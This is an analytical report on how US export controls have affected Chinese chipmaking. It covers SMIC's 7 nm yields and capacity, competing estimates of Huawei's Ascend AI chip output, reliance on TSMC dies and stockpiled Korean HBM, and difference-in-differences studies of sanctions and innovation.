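AI chips use much more silicon. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, joins two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, according to Epoch AI. A wafer has room for about 80 such dies. A 20 per cent yield gives 16 good dies, enough for eight chips, and a 60 per cent yield gives 48, enough for 24.

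In practice the larger die would have the lower yield. The table is based on the yield formula used earlier for the Kirin 9000S and on the assumption that defects are equally common on all three dies.

| | Phone die, 140 mm² | Ascend 950 die, 400 mm² | Ascend 910C die, 665 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 449 | 143 | 80 |
| Good dies per wafer if 60% of phone dies work | 270 | 33 | 7 |
| Good dies per wafer if 20% of phone dies work | 90 | 1 or 2 | Almost none |

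The formula underestimates the share of large dies that can be sold, because defects tend to cluster and designers can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip. Still, a yield figure means little without the die size. SemiAnalysis called the yields on SMIC's N+2 process good in 2023, but in 2025 it called SMIC's 7 nm-class yields poor. Both descriptions could be true, because the defect density that SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 implies that 82 per cent of 140 mm² dies would work, but only 39 per cent of 665 mm² dies.

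### Estimates of SMIC's capacity

When TechInsights found the first SMIC 7 nm chip in 2022, Abt inferred from the difficulty of working without EUV that the company's production capability would be "very limited". The 2023 figure of 35,000 wafers a month, from Gregory Allen's industry source, covered two Shanghai fabs that could also make 14 nm chips.

The most detailed estimates come from SemiAnalysis, which tracks fab construction and tool purchases. In April 2025 it expected SMIC's advanced capacity to reach nearly 50,000 wafers a month that year, across Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. In September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, forecast a capacity of 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these numbers conservative.

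They write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would yield "millions" of Ascend dies a month. They presumably meant millions a year, because 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even if every die works.

The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the 90 or so immersion scanners Chinese companies bought in 2024 could support several million 7 nm-class wafers a year, compared with 540,000 a year at SMIC's rate of 45,000 a month. The institute's figure is much higher because it is a ceiling for the scanners alone. It assumes that every scanner is installed and printing advanced chips, and it leaves out the limits of a fab's other tools. Still, the comparison suggests that China could increase its output of advanced wafers without buying another scanner.

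Both organisations want tighter controls, and a high estimate of Chinese capacity makes those controls seem more urgent. But SemiAnalysis also sells its data to investors and chip companies, who would notice if it were regularly wrong. No one has published an independent count to check the data against.

### Where the 20 per cent yield came from

The American Enterprise Institute says SMIC's 5 nm process has yields as low as 20 per cent and costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's. Both figures are weakly sourced, because the institute cites only a March 2025 news item on the hardware site TechPowerUp, T0@st's *SMIC Reportedly On Track to Finalize 5 nm Process in 2025*.

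The cost figure dates back to at least a February 2024 Financial Times report. According to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*, three people connected to Chinese chip designers told the newspaper that SMIC charged 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC for 5 nm and 7 nm products. They also said SMIC's yield at 7 nm was less than a third of TSMC's.

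The sources described SMIC's prices, but later reports presented them as its costs. Prices are a poor guide to costs here because SMIC has no domestic rival and its customers cannot have their chips made in Taiwan. The sources were also close to those customers, who had reason to complain about what they paid.

Later reports attached the yield figure to a different node. A year after the Financial Times report, Wccftech cited data from the Korean broker Kiwoom Securities, relayed by a social media account that collects industry rumours, and reported that the yield at 5 nm was one-third of TSMC's. A Korean article reposted on SemiWiki instead says the Kiwoom analyst expected a yield of around 30 per cent, which is an absolute figure rather than a fraction of TSMC's. A third of TSMC's yield would be 27 per cent if TSMC's were 80 per cent, and 20 per cent if it were 60. The second calculation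 may be how the lowest figure arose, but none of the earlier reports gives that figure.

The estimate was also a forecast, because SMIC had not finished the process in early 2025. The N+3 chips that arrived later that year fell well short of the expected 5 nm density. The American Enterprise Institute quoted the forecast in 2026, after those chips had come out.

Chip engineers gave Asia Times higher estimates in the week of the Financial Times report, saying SMIC might manage yields of 50 per cent at 7 nm and 30 to 40 per cent at 5 nm. None of these sources gave a die size. The public evidence is consistent with a 7 nm yield on phone chips anywhere from about a quarter to over 80 per cent, and that range has not narrowed much since 2023.

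### What US officials said

American officials have had to estimate Chinese production because lawmakers keep asking whether the controls work. After the Mate 60 Pro appeared in 2023, Thea Kendler, then the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export administration, told a House panel that "neither the performance nor yields may match the market of the device". Kendler took this as a sign that the controls were slowing China. Tom's Hardware's *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips* objected that Huawei planned to sell tens of millions of phones in 2023 and 2024. By the arithmetic above, SMIC could have made enough chips for 30 million phones a year even at a 20 per cent yield, though this would have used most of its advanced capacity. Kendler was right that the chip performed worse than the last one TSMC made for Huawei.

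On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend AI chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", and that most or all of them would go to companies in China, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported the figure as 200,000. Kessler also warned lawmakers against a false sense of security.

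Three months later, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis called that number "significantly off the mark" and estimated that Huawei would produce 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, including 653,000 of the 910C. Epoch AI estimates 800,000, but the two estimates are not fully independent because Epoch AI uses a lot of SemiAnalysis' data. The American Enterprise Institute also gives 800,000 as Huawei's reported shipments for 2025, but its source is a newspaper article from April of that year, so the number must have been a plan.

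Kessler's figure of 200,000 was too low by a factor of about four as a forecast of how many Ascends Huawei would produce. Kessler may have been counting only chips that Huawei could make entirely from new Chinese dies, which would give a much lower number than including stored foreign parts. But Kessler didn't mention that limit when describing Huawei's production capacity, and Patel and colleagues think SMIC's own dies would have supported far more than 200,000 chips.

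In June 2025 officials had cited a low estimate of Huawei's output as evidence that the controls were working. In December the White House approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, partly because it estimated that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, which it took to mean that withholding Nvidia's chips was pointless. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), who opposed the sales, wrote to the commerce secretary that it was "far from clear" that China could make the 910C at scale, or at all. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked Congress in July 2026 for more than twice as much money for enforcement but gave no new estimate of Huawei's output.

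### Foreign dies and foreign memory

TSMC made the dies for many of the Ascends that Huawei produced in 2024 and 2025, so those chips are weak evidence of how many Chinese fabs made. Huawei got the dies through an intermediary, Sophgo, which ordered the wafers without disclosing where they would go. The lowest reported figure is more than 2 million dies. Patel and colleagues put it at more than 2.9 million, and the House committee's letter gives a figure of nearly 3 million.

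Huawei's reported spending roughly fits the higher estimate. Epoch AI says Huawei paid about $500 million for the wafers. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gave a similar sum in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, but cautioned that it was unconfirmed. At a typical price of about $10,000 for a 7 nm wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, enough for 4 million dies. Getting 2.9 million working dies would take a yield of about 72 per cent, which is high for a die this size but possible on a mature process if designers can switch off faulty cores.

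Those 50,000 wafers are about as many as SMIC's advanced lines can process in a month, and they supplied Huawei for most of two years. By Patel and colleagues' estimates, Huawei's 2025 production used about 1.46 million dies, since each 910C needs two and each older 910B needs one. The 507,000 Ascends produced in 2024 were mostly 910Bs, so they used at most 760,000 dies. The total for both years is about 2.2 million dies, or nearly 2.8 million if one package in five failed during assembly, as Epoch AI assumes. The dies from TSMC could therefore have been enough for every Ascend that Huawei produced in those years. SMIC did make some of the dies, though these totals alone do not prove it.

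The memory was foreign as well. Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, and CXMT was not yet making much of it. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024, after months of press reports that they were coming, and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month and 11.4 million in all. Including stacks from other suppliers, China obtained about 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

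The committee's letter reports that TechInsights took apart a 910C in October 2025 and found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* adds that the memory was HBM2E, an older generation, and that both Korean companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls. Such a chip contains no advanced silicon made in China. The rest of it is mainly packaging and the interposer, a slab of silicon that carries wiring but usually no transistors. Huawei designed the chip and sold it as a Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Other 910Cs may well contain SMIC dies, since a teardown covers only the samples the laboratory bought.

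Counting Ascend chips can therefore be a misleading way to measure the effect of the controls. The totals for 2024 and 2025 overstate what Chinese fabs could make, and if the total fell when the stocks ran out, that would not mean the fabs had got worse.

### Output in 2026

Forecasts for 2026 varied widely, partly because some counted chips and others counted dies. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies, according to Bloomberg reporting that Particle.news summarises. The Wall Street Journal, cited by Epoch AI, reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips. At two dies per chip, that would take 3 million dies, almost twice as many as in the Bloomberg plan. Notebookcheck, drawing on TechInsights and SemiAnalysis, expected shortages of memory and dies to limit 910C production to about a million.

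| Forecast for 2026 | Source | Interest or basis |
|---|---|---|
| "A few million" 910Cs | White House officials, quoted by the House Select Committee on China | Justifying Nvidia's sales to China |
| About 1 million 910Cs | Notebookcheck | Press summary of two research firms |
| About 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million Ascend dies | Bloomberg, via Particle.news | Huawei's reported plan |
| About 300,000 910Cs without more foreign HBM | Patel and colleagues | Memory supply; argues for stricter HBM controls |
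| 1.5 million Ascends, of which 430,000 are 910Cs | Epoch AI | Memory supply, including stocks and smuggling |

Epoch AI's estimate is the latest and the easiest to check, because it gives a source of memory for each group of chips. About 750,000 are Ascend 950PRs, which seem to use cheaper, slower memory in place of HBM. Another 430,000 are 910Cs that use the last of the Korean stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025. The rest are 950DTs, a version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory. About 240,000 of these use Chinese-made HBM and about 80,000 use smuggled HBM. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because it infers them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

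Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that Huawei could not make a million Ascend chips in 2026. Their forecast that domestic HBM would support 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs was close, but they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the most demanding AI work. Huawei used slower memory anyway in a chip designed for prefill, the stage in which a model reads a prompt. Prefill depends less on memory speed.

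Epoch AI estimates that even 1.5 million Ascends have the computing power of only 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 per cent of the computing power it expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

The 2026 estimate also gives a rough test of SMIC's yield, because Huawei has used up most of its TSMC dies and the Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC. The two versions of the 950 need about 2.1 million dies of 400 mm². If 60 per cent of SMIC's phone dies work, the earlier table implies that SMIC needs about 5,400 wafers a month to make them. If only 20 per cent work, it needs about 124,000 wafers a month, twice its estimated capacity. Spare cores would reduce the number of wafers needed, but a yield as low as 20 per cent on phone chips is hard to reconcile with volume production of the 950.

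### Hua Hong and the queue for SMIC

In March 2026 SMIC was still the only Chinese company producing 7 nm chips, according to *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Patel and colleagues had cited suggestions that Huawei's own fab network might out-produce SMIC by 2026, so the network was behind schedule.

The same report says Huali, the contract chipmaking arm of Hua Hong, was preparing a 7 nm process at its Shanghai plant. The Decoder's *Hua Hong becomes the second Chinese chipmaker to crack 7nm manufacturing* gives a target of several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 and says Huawei and the toolmaker SiCarrier helped. If the target is 5,000, it would equal about a twelfth of SMIC's estimated capacity for the year. Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* compares the plan with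 the 1.3 million wafers a month that TSMC processes across all its nodes.

Hua Hong may matter more for the spread of manufacturing knowledge. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to. A second fab that starts with a working process can skip much of SMIC's trial and error, and controls that name only SMIC's plants would not cover it. A commercial foundry would not normally share its best process with its nearest domestic rival, so this looks like state coordination rather than a market response to the controls, although the controls contributed heavily to the shortage that prompted it.

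Demand for SMIC's advanced lines far exceeds what they can make. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* gives Huawei 43 per cent of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 and the AI-chip designer Cambricon 11 per cent. If that capacity is 60,000 wafers a month, as Patel and colleagues estimate, Huawei's share would be about 26,000. The Chinese government was already rationing SMIC's capacity in Huawei's favour in November 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the committee's letter. The US rule of November 2026 cut off more Chinese designers from TSMC, which can only increase demand for SMIC's capacity.

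### Memory, machines, yield or money

Money is the least likely limit on China's production of advanced chips. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC's quarterly revenue passed $3 billion for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, and its profit nearly tripled from a year earlier to $479 million. SMIC was using 93.7 per cent of its capacity and told customers to expect higher prices. Most of that business is in older chips, but it shows that SMIC has more orders than it can fill. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei's network spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

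Memory is probably the tightest limit on Huawei's AI chips in 2026. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC. This suggests that memory was the more pressing need, although Beijing may have thought the other requests hopeless. Huawei's decision to build half its 2026 chips without HBM is stronger evidence, because doing so meant accepting half the memory bandwidth of the 910C.

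For the other designers in the queue, the limit is SMIC's supply of good dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025, but they were writing about Huawei's Ascends, and Huawei gets its wafers first. They may also have been too hopeful about yield. They calculate that, with enough memory, SMIC could have supported over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. Even if SMIC used all 60,000 wafers a month for 910Cs, that would require a yield of about 17 per cent on a 665 mm² die. If 60 per cent of its phone dies work, the simple formula gives 9 per cent for a die that size. Epoch AI assumes that memory will remain the limit until 2028 and notes that its estimates become upper bounds if logic or packaging runs short first.

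The effects of machines and yield on output are hard to separate, because a fab can make up for bad dies by running more wafers. China bought many scanners in 2023 and 2024, so its stock of them probably isn't the immediate obstacle. Installing them, finding the other tools for a complete line and raising yields on N+3 all take time. According to Ma, SMIC's Zhao Haijun said in November 2026 that the industry expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028.

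The evidence that the controls held back volume is therefore stronger than the evidence that they delayed 7 nm. The best-documented case is memory, where CXMT had to start almost from nothing once foreign supplies stopped. Even there, Washington's warning let China stockpile enough to last into 2026. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, so this limit should ease too.

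The queue of designers at SMIC gives some support to the view that the controls pushed China forward. Fifteen designers would not be competing for SMIC's most expensive wafers if they could all order from TSMC, and SMIC's advanced capacity has grown from very little in 2022 to perhaps 60,000 wafers a month. The large Ascend totals of 2024 and 2025 do not support this view, because so many of the dies came from Taiwan. They fit better with the view that much of China's progress is explained by foreign supplies, which by then included finished dies and memory as well as machines.

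## Do sanctions make Chinese firms innovate more or less?

Huawei's spending on research and development (R&D) kept rising after the company went on the Entity List in 2019, but more slowly than before. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) reports that Huawei spent 101.5 billion yuan on R&D in 2018 and 161.5 billion in 2022. That is a rise of 59 per cent, or about 12 per cent a year, compared with about 19 per cent a year from 2015 to 2018. These figures don't show whether the listing raised or lowered Huawei's spending, because that depends on what the company would have spent if it had not been listed.

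Economists have tried to answer this kind of question by studying many sanctioned firms at once. Some find that patenting and research rose after sanctions, some find that they fell, and some find no clear change.

### How the comparison works

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers take firms that a control hit and similar firms that it did not, and record how much each group changed from before the control to after it. The estimated effect is the gap between the two changes:

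effect = (sanctioned firms after − before) − (comparison firms after − before)

When sanctioned firms and comparison firms start with different numbers of patents, the estimated effect of sanctions can be positive or negative depending on whether growth is measured in patents or percentages. Suppose sanctioned firms go from 20 patents a year to 30, while comparison firms go from 10 to 16. The sanctioned firms' annual total rose by four more patents than the comparison firms' did, which suggests that sanctions increased patenting. But it grew by 50 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the comparison firms, which suggests that sanctions reduced it.

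Comparing sanctioned firms with unsanctioned ones is fair only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the export control. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check that the two groups changed at similar rates in earlier years, and often pair each sanctioned firm with an unsanctioned one of similar size and patent record. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) add that firms must not have reacted before the control was imposed, and that enough similar firms must remain unsanctioned. YMTC, for example, did react early, when it began removing American suppliers in 2019. The control must also not affect the unsanctioned firms in the comparison, but in China it often does.

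### The rule of 2007

The study with the cleanest design examines a much older control. In June 2007, the United States restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but after public comments officials dropped 18 and controlled the other 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2000 to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

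Relative to the comparison firms, the rule reduced the affected firms' imports of controlled goods by 89.5 per cent from the United States and by 55.4 per cent from all countries combined. Their R&D spending rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Patents rose in technologies related to the controlled goods, but also in unrelated ones.

Liu and colleagues take the rise in unrelated patents as a sign that firms adapted broadly, but it could also mean that something other than the rule was raising patents at these firms. Officials had not dropped the 18 categories at random. The largest controlled category was electrical machinery, which includes semiconductors, while the dropped products were mostly other machinery and optical or surgical instruments. Hayakawa and Yang cite research showing that Chinese makers of computers and telecoms equipment were unusually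 prone to strategic patenting during a national patent boom from 2007 to 2011. The main comparison allows for different trends in each county but not in each industry, so it may attribute part of that boom to the rule.

When Liu and colleagues matched the firms more closely, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it.

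The study found that Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods increased their related patents by 361 per cent, but from almost nothing. The increase was 0.07 patents per firm per year, or about one extra patent a year for every fourteen suppliers. The study also had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, seven years after the rule, so its sample may over-represent firms that had done well in the meantime.

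### Patents after a firm goes on the Entity List

The evidence on the Entity List is more mixed. In a World Bank paper, *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found 182 sanctioned firms in an international patent database. For firms listed between 2013 and 2019, they estimated that listing cut patent applications by 9.9 per cent. When they weighted patents by how often later patents cited them, a rough measure of quality, the estimated fall was 14.0 per cent.

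The whole decline in patents came from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Sanctioned firms without such partners filed no fewer patents, and on one measure they filed more. On average, sanctioned firms also worked more with inventors from advanced Asian economies, including Taiwan and South Korea, where Liang Mong-song had worked before joining SMIC. This suggests that sanctions harm innovation partly by cutting firms off from collaborators, and that some firms can find new ones.

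Two studies of publicly traded companies found that patents rose. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) reports an increase of about 66 per cent for 30 sanctioned companies between 2017 and 2022. The paper takes this figure directly from a logarithmic coefficient of 0.664, which corresponds to an increase of about 94 per cent.

Either figure is hard to attribute to sanctions alone. The rise began in the year firms were listed, but new research usually takes longer to produce a patent, so some firms may have been filing patents on inventions they already had. The sanctioned companies also typically filed about three times as many patents as the others before they were sanctioned. Zhang and colleagues adjust for differences between firms and find no sign that the two groups' patent trends were already diverging, but a divergence would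 be easy to miss with only 30 sanctioned companies.

The other study, an early draft of *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025), covers 46 sanctioned companies. Their patent applications were 66 to 97 per cent higher after they were sanctioned, depending on the model. However, the patent models compare these companies with others in the same industry and year without accounting for how many applications each company filed before the sanctions. Over the whole period, the sanctioned companies averaged 32 applications a year and the others 16, so much of the apparent increase may be a difference that existed before the sanctions.

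The draft stresses invention patents, the most demanding of China's three types. It finds a statistically significant rise in grants of these patents, but not in applications. Because the patent office takes time to examine applications, many patents granted soon after a listing will be for work the company did before it.

### Research spending and the size of firms

Liu, Ruan and Zheng also found that sanctioned companies raised their annual R&D spending by 195 million to 248 million yuan more than other companies did. This result depends on the units, as in the invented example above. Sanctioned companies spent an average of 684 million yuan a year and the others 199 million. If both groups had increased their spending by 40 per cent, the gap would have widened by about 194 million yuan without any effect of sanctions. The study's adjustments for company size should remove some of this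 difference, but perhaps not all.

Hayakawa and Yang studied much the same population, publicly traded companies from 2015 to 2022, but measured R&D in logarithms, which compares percentage changes. They also matched sanctioned companies with similar unsanctioned ones. They found no significant change in R&D spending, either in total or relative to assets. Their matched results follow companies for only a year after they were sanctioned, so they don't rule out a slower response.

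They also offer a possible explanation for why earlier studies found a rise in "R&D intensity", meaning research spending divided by assets. In their main estimate, the sanctioned companies' assets fell by about 6 per cent, which would raise R&D intensity by about 6 per cent even if research spending stayed the same. But the fall in assets disappeared when they used a second method, so this explanation is not established.

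Sanctions seem to have shrunk other firms far more. Albertson and colleagues studied 149 sanctioned firms, publicly traded and private, from 2012 to 2024. Sanctions reduced their revenue by 58 per cent, their assets by 36 per cent and their staff by 33 per cent, but had no significant effect on their solvency. The solvency result is partly due to the sample, which includes only firms that were still reporting three years after they were sanctioned.

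If a firm lost 58 per cent of its revenue but kept its research budget constant, its ratio of research spending to revenue would more than double. Zhang and colleagues used a ratio of this kind as their alternative measure of innovation, so a rise in it is weak evidence of greater effort.

Oddly, Hayakawa and Yang found no significant fall in income. The most likely reason is that the firms were different. Firms in the study by Albertson and colleagues had an average of about 640 employees before listing, while a typical sanctioned company in the draft by Liu, Ruan and Zheng had about 3,200. Large publicly traded companies may have larger reserves and better access to state help. Government subsidies to the companies in Hayakawa and Yang's study rose by about 23 per cent when those companies were sanctioned.

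### Suppliers

The evidence that sanctions redirected business within China is more consistent. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examined 92 Chinese targets of US export controls. In the three years after a firm was targeted, it formed 49 to 60 per cent more relationships with Chinese suppliers than comparison firms did, and ended about 70 to 76 per cent more relationships with American suppliers. Its total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Suppliers in other countries also earned more revenue, which fits the large sales that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers made to sanctioned Chinese companies.

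These figures count a cable supplier the same as a supplier of etching machines, so they do not measure whether the replacements were as good. Investors at least expected Chinese suppliers to benefit. Liu, Ruan and Zheng report, on a poster for a later version of their study, that shares of sanctioned firms' Chinese suppliers gained 3.48 per cent more than expected in the days around an announcement, while those of their American suppliers lost 2.93 per cent.

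It is less clear whether the suppliers also innovated more. Cao and colleagues found slightly more patents in the fields that sanctioned technologies build on, and fewer in the fields that build on them. In their January 2025 draft, Liu, Ruan and Zheng reported that patents fell among sanctioned firms' direct suppliers but rose in the suppliers' industries. Their later poster reports that patents rose among the direct suppliers too, led by state-owned companies. Because this reverses the draft's result, the finding on direct suppliers is not yet solid.

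### Why the results disagree

| Study | Firms affected | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of 59 controlled product categories | 2000–2013 | R&D up 49%, patents up 41% |
| Cao and colleagues | Sanctioned firms in international patent data | Listings of 2013–2019 | Patents down 10%, or 14% adjusted for quality |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 publicly traded companies | 2017–2022 | Patents up 66%, as reported |
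| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | 46 publicly traded companies | Listings up to 2023 | More patents; R&D up 195–248 million yuan |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded companies | 2015–2022 | No clear change in R&D; subsidies up 23% |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 public and private firms | 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58%, staff down 33% |
| Crosignani and colleagues | 92 targets of US export controls | Up to 2023 | 49–60% more new Chinese suppliers |

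Part of the disagreement over patents is about which ones to count. Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents, while the main figure from Zhang and colleagues includes all types of patent applications in their data, only about half of which were for inventions. A firm that files more minor patents and fewer important ones could look less innovative in the first study and more innovative in the second.

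The studies also use different patent databases. Cao and colleagues used international records and found that listing discouraged applications abroad in particular. Sanctioned firms that expect to lose foreign customers have less reason to protect their inventions in those countries, so some of that fall may reflect lost markets rather than less innovation. Even the Chinese databases seem inconsistent with each other. A typical sanctioned company filed more than 20 patents a year in Zhang and colleagues' data, but the median in Liu, Ruan and Zheng's data is zero. Both samples cover similar groups of technology companies, so many of the zeros are probably gaps in the records.

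The period matters because the controls changed. The 2007 rule covered particular goods that exporters knew, or should have known, were for military use, while an Entity Listing usually covers everything subject to US export rules. A firm may be able to develop a substitute for one imported component, but it is harder to replace most of its American suppliers and research partners at once.

All these estimates also compare sanctioned firms with unsanctioned ones that the sanctions may also have affected. Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers of a targeted firm also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps fearing that those customers would pass the goods on. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that unsanctioned companies importing the same kinds of goods raised their R&D spending too. The estimates understate any increase in innovation at sanctioned firms if sanctions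 also make the comparison firms innovate more, and understate any decrease if they make the comparison firms innovate less, as Cao and colleagues found in the same technology fields.

### From patents to nodes

These studies provide fair evidence of effort by Chinese firms. Those that lost American suppliers looked for Chinese ones, and many firms applied for more patents, at least after 2007. None of the studies measures whether a factory could make a better chip, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra innovation led to lasting improvements in technology.

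Patents are an especially poor measure of progress in manufacturing processes. A patent publishes the invention, so chipmakers keep many of their recipes secret, and SMIC had even more reason to do so after the US added it to the Entity List. A firm may also put more effort into innovation because it is in a worse position. Any of these studies would count SMIC's work on quadruple patterning as innovation, but a company with EUV machines would not need most of it.

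Selection is a more serious problem for chips than for most products. Hayakawa and Yang found that more productive and more heavily subsidised companies were more likely to be sanctioned, as one would expect, since US officials were targeting companies whose technology worried them. Researchers can match firms on size or past patents, but not on work the firms have kept secret. If Liang's letter is accurate, a researcher who dated SMIC's 7 nm process by the first chips that outsiders found would wrongly conclude that SMIC developed it after being added to the Entity List.

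The extra subsidies are hard to interpret for a similar reason. If Beijing paid them because of the sanctions, any research they funded is an effect of the sanctions. If it would have supported these companies anyway, the method's estimate of the sanctions' effect includes the effect of Chinese industrial policy.

The method also cannot measure the effects of some of the most important controls. The October 2022 rules applied to all of China, so there are no unaffected Chinese fabs to compare with the affected ones. There is also no comparison group for the block on EUV machines, which in practice affected a single buyer.

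That buyer, SMIC, has no close match among other chipmakers. Its nearest Chinese rival, Hua Hong, was years behind and is now taking over SMIC's processes. Abroad, the Taiwanese foundry UMC and the American foundry GlobalFoundries could have bought EUV machines, but in 2018 both decided to stop at 12 or 14 nm because going further cost too much. SMIC made remarkable progress under the controls compared with those two, but it fell behind Samsung, which did adopt EUV. The answer therefore depends on which company SMIC is compared with, and no statistical test can show which one it would have resembled without the controls.
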